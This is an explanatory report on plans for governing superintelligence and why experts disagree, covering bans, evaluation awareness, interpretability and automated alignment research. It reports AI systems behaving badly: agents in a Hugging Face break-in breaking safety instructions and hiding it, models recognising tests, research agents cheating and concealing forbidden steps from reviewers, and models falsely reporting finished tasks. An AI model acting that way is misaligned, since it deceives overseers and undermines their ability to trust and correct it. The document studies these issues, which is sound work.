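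Some supporters of a ban would use the time to make people more intelligent, through genetic or other methods, hoping that smarter people could solve alignment or find another way forward. The Plan A author replied that smarter people might build superintelligence faster, and that raising intelligence across the whole population would almost certainly take more than 30 years. A ban that depends on this method would therefore have to last for generations.

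The MIRI proposal describes how to stop in much more detail than how to start again. It would ban superintelligence until people can develop it safely, and the *Statement on Superintelligence* has a similar condition. Neither specifies what evidence would show that the condition has been met. MIRI could fairly answer that nobody knows enough yet to write a good test, and that a bad one would be dangerous. Even so, experts who support the ban today have not agreed on how to make AI more capable.

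### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption that the world needs a single plan for superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and both from the much slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades too, which would leave time to notice and correct problems.

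Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence alone gives a system power. They argue that an AI becomes dangerous when people let it control important things, and that organisations can limit that control with audits, access rules and human oversight. They put less trust in making the model itself safe. A model used to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so email filters and alert employees are a better defence than relying on the model to detect the user's purpose.

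For the same reason, they prefer resilience to restrictions on who may build AI. Resilience means society can absorb a failure and recover from it, for example because software is harder to hack or because companies report incidents quickly. Restrictions may fail completely if one developer escapes them, while many separate defences are less likely to fail together. Restrictions also concentrate power in the few companies and governments that can still build AI.

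The most serious objection is that AI companies can use a new model in their own research on the day they finish it, without waiting for factories or hospitals to reorganise. Kokotajlo complains that these companies are automating their own jobs first, and says the world would be much safer if they automated them last. If AIs made AI research much faster, capabilities could grow for years before slow adoption elsewhere had any effect. Resilience would also help little against a failure from which nobody could recover.

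Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that AI research has bottlenecks too, such as expensive experiments, and that capability still becomes power only through access to money, machines and institutions. Evidence from the past year supports both sides to some extent. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen much faster than a reader of their essay would have expected, but the index measures whether AI can do freelance projects, not how quickly companies hand the work over. Narayanan and Kapoor could treat the Hugging Face break-in as a security failure with known remedies, while Kokotajlo could treat it as a small example of an AI acting against its developer's wishes.

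The two camps disagree less about what to do now. In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo and two of his colleagues published *Common Ground between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI is likely to remain a normal technology until somebody builds strong AGI, which would not be normal if it arrived and spread soon. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AIs should not yet control critical systems, and that governments need more ability to track what AI companies are doing. Both sides support transparency, audits and the spread of useful AI through the economy, and both would regard a secret intelligence explosion as dangerous.

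This agreement is valuable because the participants began so far apart. Much of their dispute is now about whether strong AGI is close, which will become clear with time. They still have not agreed on what anyone should do if it is close, and a plan for superintelligence has to cover that case.

### How the plans compare

None of the four approaches meets McCluskey's standard yet. OpenAI's three stages may be as specific as Waymo's methods were in 2020, but they cover only the next few models, well short of superintelligence. Plan A extends to superintelligence, but several of its later steps depend on tools that do not exist. The Apollo engineers also depended on untested machines in 1967, but they had a strong theory of how those machines should behave.

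| Approach | Specificity | Breadth of support | Stated condition for proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | High for the next models, low for superintelligence | Leading developers and the White House; many safety advocates object | A company judges that its safeguards are sufficient |
| Plan A | High for the treaty, lower for alignment | Some safety researchers; no government has adopted it | Alignment is solved, with no agreed test |
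| Prohibition | High for stopping, low for restarting | Many public signatures and some researchers; the US government opposes global AI rules | Superintelligence can be developed safely, with no agreed test |
| Normal technology | Moderate for present risks, low for superintelligence | Some academics; critics share several of its near-term policies | None, since development continues by default |

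## Why AI experts still disagree

None of the four plans has the support of most experts, and making the plans more detailed would not be enough to change that. Experts who study the same AI systems disagree about how far their findings apply to more capable systems, how much to trust the tests, and what it would mean for an AI to be aligned. Many also work for the companies whose plans they would have to judge, or for competitors.

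### Nobody can test a superintelligence in advance

Geoffrey Irving leads research at Resolution, an alignment nonprofit, and was previously chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, after working on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (October 2026), he estimates a roughly 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone. He doesn't claim this figure is precise. He chose it because several of the most basic debates about AI are still open, and he thinks experts can't expect to settle them until it is too late to change course. He therefore wants a pause now and warns against letting difficult disputes delay urgent decisions.

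If Irving is right, experts cannot agree in time that superintelligence is safe. The prohibition that the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for would then never end. But no such prohibition exists, and companies are still building AI while experts disagree.

Irving explained his reasons in an interview that Tom Reed recorded in June for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said the leading companies all plan to train models to have a good character, use AI to help supervise AI, and watch closely for bad behaviour. He thinks this could work, but he doesn't think anyone has a strong argument that it will. All the evidence comes from models that are still weaker than humans in important ways. He expects a "phase shift" when models overtake the people supervising them, and experiments on weaker models can't show how models will behave after that.

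His example is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022. The team had trained it mainly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. Then they trained it to write poetry. It still answered questions without racism, but it readily wrote horrible racist poems, so the good behaviour had not carried over to a new kind of task.

Sparrow's developers could see the problem, change the training and try again, but Irving thinks this may not be possible with a superintelligence. If an experiment to make a model more capable fails, the developer gets a weak model and repeats the experiment, whereas a serious enough alignment failure may be irreversible. This risk also limits what experts can learn from experiments. Someone who doubts that AI can do a task may change their mind when the next model does it, but developers can't safely run a comparable test to convince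 someone who doubts that a superintelligence would stay under control.

The disagreement about whether good behaviour carries over to larger models is older than any current model. Irving recalls arguing about it with Dario Amodei at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that if developers trained a model on good behaviour and then made it larger, the larger model would behave well too. Irving doubted it. The two still disagree after years of new models, although Irving accepts that better models may generalise better.

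The behaviour of current models does little to settle how safe future ones will be. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned". He said he would probably prefer the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection to those of a median human, but he remained very worried about future models.

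The best reply is that weaker systems still provide partial evidence. In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's models. Researchers had said for years that people could lose control of an AI if it had a misaligned goal, could pursue that goal, and worked in surroundings that let it do so. In the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio says the break-in matters because all three conditions have now occurred together outside a laboratory.

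The panel offers two readings of the incident. The first is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are falling behind capabilities. The second, which the panel considers more serious, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Engineers know how to fix poor security, so an expert who accepts only the first reading has much less reason to change their view of superintelligence.

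The panel leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them, a concern similar to Irving's worry about the phase shift. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

Tests of weaker AI systems also give better evidence of danger than of safety in stronger ones. If a fairly weak agent can escape its limits, a stronger one probably can too, unless the safeguards improve, but a weak agent staying within its limits is much weaker evidence about a stronger one. Experiments on existing models can therefore lead experts to agree that a danger exists well before they agree that a plan removes it.

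Some researchers are looking for evidence that applies to future models as well as current ones. Apollo Research tests models for scheming (secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend), but its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says these tests are now its second priority. The tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Apollo now mainly studies how behaviour changes as developers train models on longer tasks and as models become more aware of their situation. A trend that held over several generations would be the closest AI equivalent to the cryptographers' calculations of how much harder an attack becomes as the key gets longer, though it could still miss a sudden change.

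Irving favors a theoretical approach. Resolution plans to use mathematical models and small experiments to reproduce problems that would otherwise appear only above human level. According to Reed, the aim may be something less than a complete proof of safety. A result might show that one family of training methods works where another fails, or prove that a popular method has a fundamental obstacle, which could justify slowing down or abandoning that method. Experts could check such a result before anyone built the system, provided they agreed that the mathematical model captured the real problem.

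### The measurements are doubtful

Experts also disagree about what the tests of existing systems measure. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) say better tools to measure AI safety are urgently needed. One reason for concern is that some models can tell when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Anyone who read only its answers and written reasoning would have missed this.

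The tool they used translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. It works like this:

1. Researchers record the model's internal state at some point as a long list of numbers.
2. One copy of the model writes a short description of the list in words.
3. A second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the words alone.
4. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is accurate, so the description has to carry real information about the original state.

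Nothing in this training directly rewards a description for being readable or true. The team therefore checked its findings about Claude with other methods.

Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 90% when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of the tests, its measured refusal rate is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 90%, or 97.2%. Its failure rate is therefore 2.8% in testing but 10% in real use. These numbers are invented, but there is some evidence of the effect. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment in which models refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks after extra training on texts that described evaluation procedures.

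Researchers could avoid the problem by understanding a model's internals so completely that they didn't have to rely on its behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team pursued that goal for years, trying to break models down into understandable parts. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on work that could help safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Smith explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Now that two of the leading teams have lowered their ambitions, a sceptic has less reason to expect a full explanation before superintelligence arrives.

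Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative for safety testers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

But the case of Claude Opus 4.6 is also the best reply to this worry, because researchers discovered what the model had not said. Lindsey thinks translating internal activity into text is tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors that use this method, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

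Researchers can test these tools by deliberately building a flawed model and asking others to find the flaw. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with AI agents as the investigators, and agents with the translation tool did better than those without it. Such experiments address the sceptic's suspicion directly because they estimate how often a hidden problem escapes detection. They would be less convincing for a superintelligence, since a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that a very capable model has reason to hide.

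### Experts start from different world views

A long discussion should help experts agree if they disagree only because they have never listened to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute held one in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

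Half of the participants were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The other half were experts concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had referred these experts. For eight weeks both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls.

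| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters and 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Median probability of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups hardly moved towards each other. The sceptics' arguments contributed little to the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the remaining disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

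The institute also asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would move two disagreeing people closer together. Most had to be answerable by 2030. The median pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant had forecasts 22.7 percentage points apart. The best crux concerned what METR, then called ARC Evals, would find about AI systems' ability to operate autonomously. Learning the answer would reduce the gap to an expected 21.48 points, only about 5% less.

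Even this crux was hard to define precisely, because one of its criteria was that a system could avoid deactivation "in the wild". A reader of the institute's summary asked whether this meant renting computers from several companies and making spare copies, or breaking into secure computing clusters, which would be much harder. Two people could see the same system do the first and still disagree about whether it met the criterion.

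Participants could name evidence that would change their own minds considerably. The institute gives the example of a concerned expert who starts at 25% and considers an event with a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If the event happens, the expert's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. But evidence that changes one person's estimate a lot need not bring two people closer to agreement. Evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 208 to raise the sceptics' final estimate of 0.12% to the concerned group's 20%. If the concerned group accepted the same evidence, their own estimate would rise to about 98%.

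The institute traced much of the disagreement to assumptions that had little to do with AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which would make rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out others on arrival, as humans did large mammals on most continents. The groups also disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

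They also gave different weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. For example, MIRI's researchers argue in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) that AI will not stop at human level, that superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, that those goals are very likely to be wrong, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous. Someone who gives each of these four steps a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up at 66%. At 50% per step the result is 6%, and at 20% it is 0.16%. Moderate differences at each step can produce very large differences in p(doom), though AI could also cause a catastrophe in ways that skip some of these steps.

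People who are all very worried about AI can still disagree because their world views differ. In August 2026, Yudkowsky and Irving debated in front of an audience. According to the transcript, *Yudkowsky & Irving debate scalable oversight* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said that aligning a superintelligence is probably beyond the reach of current human institutions, or of any that closely resemble them. Irving signaled strong disagreement with his hands. Both consider disaster a serious possibility, but only Irving thinks that research by existing institutions has a good chance of preventing it.

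The 2023 project supports only limited conclusions. It was small, and the institute chose participants because they disagreed. Most of the sceptics were not AI specialists, so the project is better evidence about forecasters and worried experts than about divisions among AI researchers. It also took place before AI agents were in wide use, and a repeat in 2026 might well find a smaller gap.

The two groups were also closer on some questions than in their headline estimates. For a wider range of harms over a thousand years, their medians were 30% and 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon AI might do severe damage and whether the damage would amount to extinction or collapse. Many sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One said a 1% risk was high, and another thought policy should be the same for a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as for a 25% chance.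 People can evidently support the same precautions without agreeing on p(doom). They would find it harder to agree on whether to launch a system, because someone who would never accept a 20% risk might accept a risk of 0.12%.

Another of the institute's findings suggests that opinion could change quickly. For both groups, a very informative crux was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks this is most likely because participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information. If so, a few respected experts could start a much larger shift. This would help consensus form in time, but the agreement would be less trustworthy because people who follow their peers add little independent evidence.

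### Alignment has several meanings

Experts who say that alignment is going well, or badly, may be talking about different things. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three meanings in the research literature:

- **Task reliability.** The AI does what its developers or users want it to do.
- **Social judiciousness.** The AI, as people actually use it, does not create or worsen harmful trends in society.
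- **Takeover avoidance.** A very capable AI does not work towards outcomes that are bad for humans, such as taking control from them.

A video recommendation system that keeps people watching, as its designers intended, is aligned in the first sense but misaligned in the second if it also makes people addicted or more polarised. It may be far too weak for the third sense to matter.

Jha and colleagues argue that progress on one meaning of alignment can be a setback for another. A researcher worried about misinformation, for example, would welcome a method that makes models state fewer falsehoods. One worried about takeover might object, because a model with a more accurate picture of the world, including its own situation, could be better at scheming against its overseers or deliberately doing badly on tests. The two could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the method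 had improved alignment.

Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, goes further, arguing that nobody can solve alignment once and for all. He argues first that there is no fixed target, because human values conflict and change, and AI may itself help to change them. Second, even with a fixed target, there is no general way to guarantee that a complex AI will meet it in every situation. Third, well-aligned AIs could still cause serious harm together through unintended competition or feedback loops.

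His second argument relies partly on mathematics. Researchers have proved that no general procedure can decide, for every system of a sufficiently powerful type, whether it has a given alignment property. For simpler neural networks such a procedure exists, but the problem is NP-hard, so solving it probably takes an impractical amount of computation in the worst cases. Rare failures also add up. If an AI takes a billion actions a day and one in a million is harmful, it takes a thousand harmful actions a day.

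If Großmann is right, a ban that ends when alignment "has been solved" would never end. He criticises MIRI for this reason, quoting its call to stop AI development until then. The objection applies less to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, because experts could agree that a particular project was acceptably safe without claiming to have solved alignment for good.

The mathematical results are also compatible with such a judgment. They concern general methods and worst cases, and Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Programmers can prove that particular programs are correct even though no method works for all programs. But developers do not currently build frontier models in a way that allows such proofs, and a superintelligence would be useful mainly in the open-ended conditions that Großmann has in mind.

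Confusion over words should be easier to remove than the other obstacles. Jha and colleagues recommend that researchers use more specific terms and say which kind of alignment an experiment is meant to measure. Pollsters could likewise ask whether a system would try to disable human oversight, instead of whether it is aligned. Clearer wording would not settle Großmann's third argument. If "safely" includes the effects of many AIs on society, economists and political scientists would have to be among the experts, and they would bring their own disagreements.

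### Rivalry, secrecy and money

Experts form and express their views amid a heated public debate. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at Anthropic and before that at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that his post drew more than 110 million views. Hubinger publicly supported him, putting the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and saying that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under control.

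The heads of several companies then agreed in public that development should slow down, according to *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026). Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and on 12 September he published an essay calling for a slower pace. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all endorsed it.

They agreed less than it seemed. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes Amodei's proposal that companies and governments coordinate, eventually including authoritarian governments. Altman stressed that "pacing" did not mean stopping and that progress would still be rapid. Neither position required anyone to wait for scientific consensus.

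Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown, saying that each company was responsible for making its own technology safe (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his view that market forces and competition would push companies to do so. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". Market pressure does lead companies to fix faults that customers notice, but it is much worse at preventing harm to people who never bought the product, and it cannot correct a disaster that nobody survives.

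Even people who want a slowdown disagree about whether one company should pause before the others. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that it should not. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied that a company could pause conditionally, moving its staff to alignment and product work and resuming training if nobody followed. Alexander thought it would be easier to get companies to promise that they would pause if their rivals did. Irving answered that such a promise would require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do.

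Irving thinks the rivalry could be easier to overcome than it looks. He told Reed that agreement among fewer than ten people, mostly company heads and national leaders, might be enough to slow development substantially. He also expects better use of existing models to keep the economy growing for years, though he concedes that stronger models would be more useful. But he finds none of the company heads wants to hear the argument for acting alone. In 2024 he told TIME that economic pressure made it hard for the companies to put safety first even if they wanted to.

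Resignations can also change how much experts seem to agree. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October, Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an appeal to staff at the leading developers. Irving had argued in June that many safety researchers should move to governments or nonprofits, because the companies already had many and one more would achieve less there.

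Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and 40 of them think its plan is unsafe. If 20 of the 40 leave, the share of doubters falls from 40% to 25%, although nobody has changed their mind. Irving suspects that something similar has already happened, with people who trust good behaviour to generalise being more likely to stay. Those who leave can speak more freely, and their judgment no longer depends on an employer. However, they lose access to the newest models and unpublished results, so they may argue from older evidence than their former colleagues.

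In *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, Bengio and Stix (2025) regard companies' private development of AI as a serious threat in itself. The most capable models exist inside companies before anyone else can study them, and until then outside experts cannot check what the companies report. On-site assessors can partly fix this, as long as they can publish what they find.

Critics make the opposite charge, that warnings about extinction benefit the companies. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, and strict rules could burden small competitors more than large ones. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's September post either as a blunder or as calculated "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

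The charge does not fit all the evidence. Coxon gave up a job to give his warning. Hubinger had published his worries about future models the previous November, long before the listing, and said in September that his own employer had no adequate plan, which was unlikely to reassure investors. Samrat X and Sharma think the company heads may be trying to fool the public, and that AI may kill everyone even if they are.

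Anyone who discounts experts' views because of financial interests should do so on both sides. That would exclude Amodei and Altman, who call for a slower pace, and Zuckerberg and Huang, who oppose one. It would leave Hinton, who quit Google in 2023 and has since warned about AI independently. He told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction did not seem unreasonable, but that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

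## Whether AI systems could help experts agree

Capable AI might remove some of these obstacles. It could do safety research much faster than people, check others' work, or explain the evidence to experts who don't have time to read it all. Kokotajlo's Plan A depends on AIs doing much of the alignment research. Mathematicians have already had to judge a large number of AI results, and in 2026 they often decided within weeks whether to believe them.

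### Proofs that a computer can check

In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-written proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts, led by the physicist David Gross, examined the proof and accepted it in November, although referees can take years to check a proof this difficult.

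The committee could work quickly because the proof was written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone who distrusts OpenAI or its model can run the check themselves. Sceptics and enthusiasts also agree in advance about what a pass means, which is often not the case with safety tests.

On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were still checking whether the definitions in the Lean code matched the standard ones. Three weeks later, Douglas and colleagues explained that a computer can check whether a formal proof is valid, but that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the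 submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof.

It is easy to state the wrong theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the code states something false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

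Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that the code did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume that it stated the main theorem. Longer definitions are harder to check. The company Axiom Math has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena does not report anyone claiming to have carefully checked all the important ones.

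Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, describes a similar problem from experience on a large project. Because checking definitions takes a lot of work, mathematicians are tempted to build on code that compiles, without examining what it means. Guu calls the result "semantic debt" and concludes that mathematicians must still rely on the judgment of expert communities.

### The Fields medallists' objection

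Other mathematicians object that a correct proof is not enough. On 11 September 2026, Tao (2026) announced a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One of its models took 88 hours, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. The medallists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but they said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that the companies' race to solve them harms mathematics.

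More than 7,000 people had signed within a week. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. For example, no individual can fully absorb the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and it may likewise take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces.

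Nguyen may well be right about mathematics, where no serious harm follows if understanding a proof takes ten years. The medallists' objection has more force for AI safety. A mathematician can know that a theorem is true without knowing why, but someone who relies on a proof about an AI system must also understand it well enough to judge whether its assumptions hold for the real system. Experts would need that understanding before the system is launched.

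### Why safety is harder to check

A computer can check a proof only against a stated theorem, and experts have not agreed on a formal definition of "safe". To write one, they would need to describe mathematically the AI, its surroundings, and every unacceptable outcome. For example, a proof that a system never sends data outside a company's network would not rule out the system persuading an employee to carry the data out.

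The Yang–Mills committee could compare OpenAI's definitions with ones that physicists already used. Safety experts would first have to agree on definitions, which is much of what they disagree about. Mistakes in those definitions would also be harder to detect. If someone accidentally states a false theorem, as in the Fermat example, the mistake will probably come to light because no valid proof exists. But defining safety too weakly makes the proof easier, so a successful check would not reveal the mistake.

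*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes between crisp and fuzzy research tasks, both of which are part of safety research. A crisp task has an answer that experts can reliably verify. A fuzzy task has no clear criterion of success, and human judgment is systematically wrong on the hardest ones.

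| Research task | What can check the answer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Proving that a program meets a specification | A proof checker | Whether the specification covers every serious harm |
| Finding a flaw in a safeguard | Repeating the attack | How many other flaws exist |
| Reducing a known fault, such as flattering users | Tests the researcher has not seen | Whether the fault persists in real use |
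| Predicting a stronger model's behaviour from a weaker one's | The stronger model, once it exists | Whether it is safe to build |
| Combining all the evidence into one probability | No agreed method | Whether the pieces of evidence share a mistake |

The second row helps explain why AI could help experts agree sooner that a plan is bad than that it is good. When Claude Mythos Preview helped find a weakness in HAWK, the cryptographers could examine the attack themselves, so they did not have to trust the model. If an AI reports that it has searched a safety plan for flaws and found none, experts have much less to examine.

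### What automated researchers have done so far

AI systems are already good at some of the checkable work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an April experiment on training a strong model with only a much weaker model as its teacher. The weak model stands in for humans who must supervise an AI smarter than themselves. A training method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

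Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, running their own experiments and sharing results on a forum, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The copies' best method scored 0.94 when the researchers applied it to mathematics and 0.47 on programming, but it did not produce a statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training systems. In their technical account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they suspect that they used the method badly, and note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents started with.

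The agents also cheated. On mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. They had deliberately chosen a problem with a single objective score, and Anthropic acknowledges that most alignment problems are less neat.

In a second experiment that covered more of the field, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*) had teams of agents try to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For all ten, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. On the seven faults for which human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one.

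That comparison gives the agents an advantage. The 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to submit an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing the tests and agents searching for methods that pass them.

Each agent had to describe its method in writing before seeing a score, and the operating system kept the hidden test out of its reach. The team found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including attempts to conceal a forbidden step from the reviewer. One copy of Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code and another approved it, so the two could easily share a blind spot. The hidden test is a stronger check because it does not depend on any AI's honesty or judgment.

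### The circularity problem

Experts who use AI to judge whether AI is safe rely on systems whose own trustworthiness is part of the question. In the usual plan, as Bowkis and colleagues describe it, people first confirm that one generation of AI agents is not secretly working against them. Those agents then help assess the next generation, and so on until superintelligence.

Small risks add up along such a chain. Suppose each assessment has a 95% chance of being right, provided all the earlier ones were. After ten generations, the chance that every assessment was right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% per step it is about 90%, but the remaining 10% chance of an error would still be a frightening risk for an irreversible decision.

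Adding more AI reviewers does not solve this, because they might all approve the same unsafe plan. That possibility caps the likelihood ratio of their approval, however many copies take part, just as the possibility that an AI recognizes tests caps the likelihood ratio of its passing them.

The chain can also fail when every agent is honest. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those that people don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that no human would, such as testing a model for secret disloyalty with a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model. And ten AI-written papers may each correctly report evidence that the next model is safe, yet all depend on the same doubtful theory of how models behave. Anyone who treats the papers as independent evidence will be far too confident that the model is safe.

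Current models are not reliably honest about their work either. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29% of samples.

The best reply is that nobody has to trust a powerful AI at the start. Developers can begin with systems weaker than human experts, whose bad intentions are often easy to spot because the systems write them down or act clumsily. Developers can also keep each step small and check the results with methods that do not depend on the AI, such as hidden tests, proof checkers and having people repeat the most important experiments. Human scientists are also biased and often wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that an invisible medium carried light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea.

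This reply is convincing for crisp tasks, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it. It weakens as the argument relies more on fuzzy judgments. It largely fails once the systems surpass the people checking them, because researchers can reliably test their methods only on models below that level. Physicists could also be wrong about light for decades without serious harm, but if an assessment of a superintelligence is too optimistic, developers may discover the mistake only after releasing the system.

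Some researchers hope to help people judge harder questions by having AIs break those questions into easier ones, or debate each other in front of a human judge. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, but some of the smaller questions would still require difficult judgments, and existing methods have no good way to combine answers that may share an error. They suggest testing such methods on questions that specialists can answer but other people cannot. If AI help reliably leads non-specialists to the right answer, that would be some evidence that it could help specialists with harder questions.

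### Evidence or persuasion

An expert facing thousands of AI-written papers will probably ask an AI to explain them. A good explanation could correct misunderstandings and point to the evidence that matters. But an AI might convince experts whether or not it was right.

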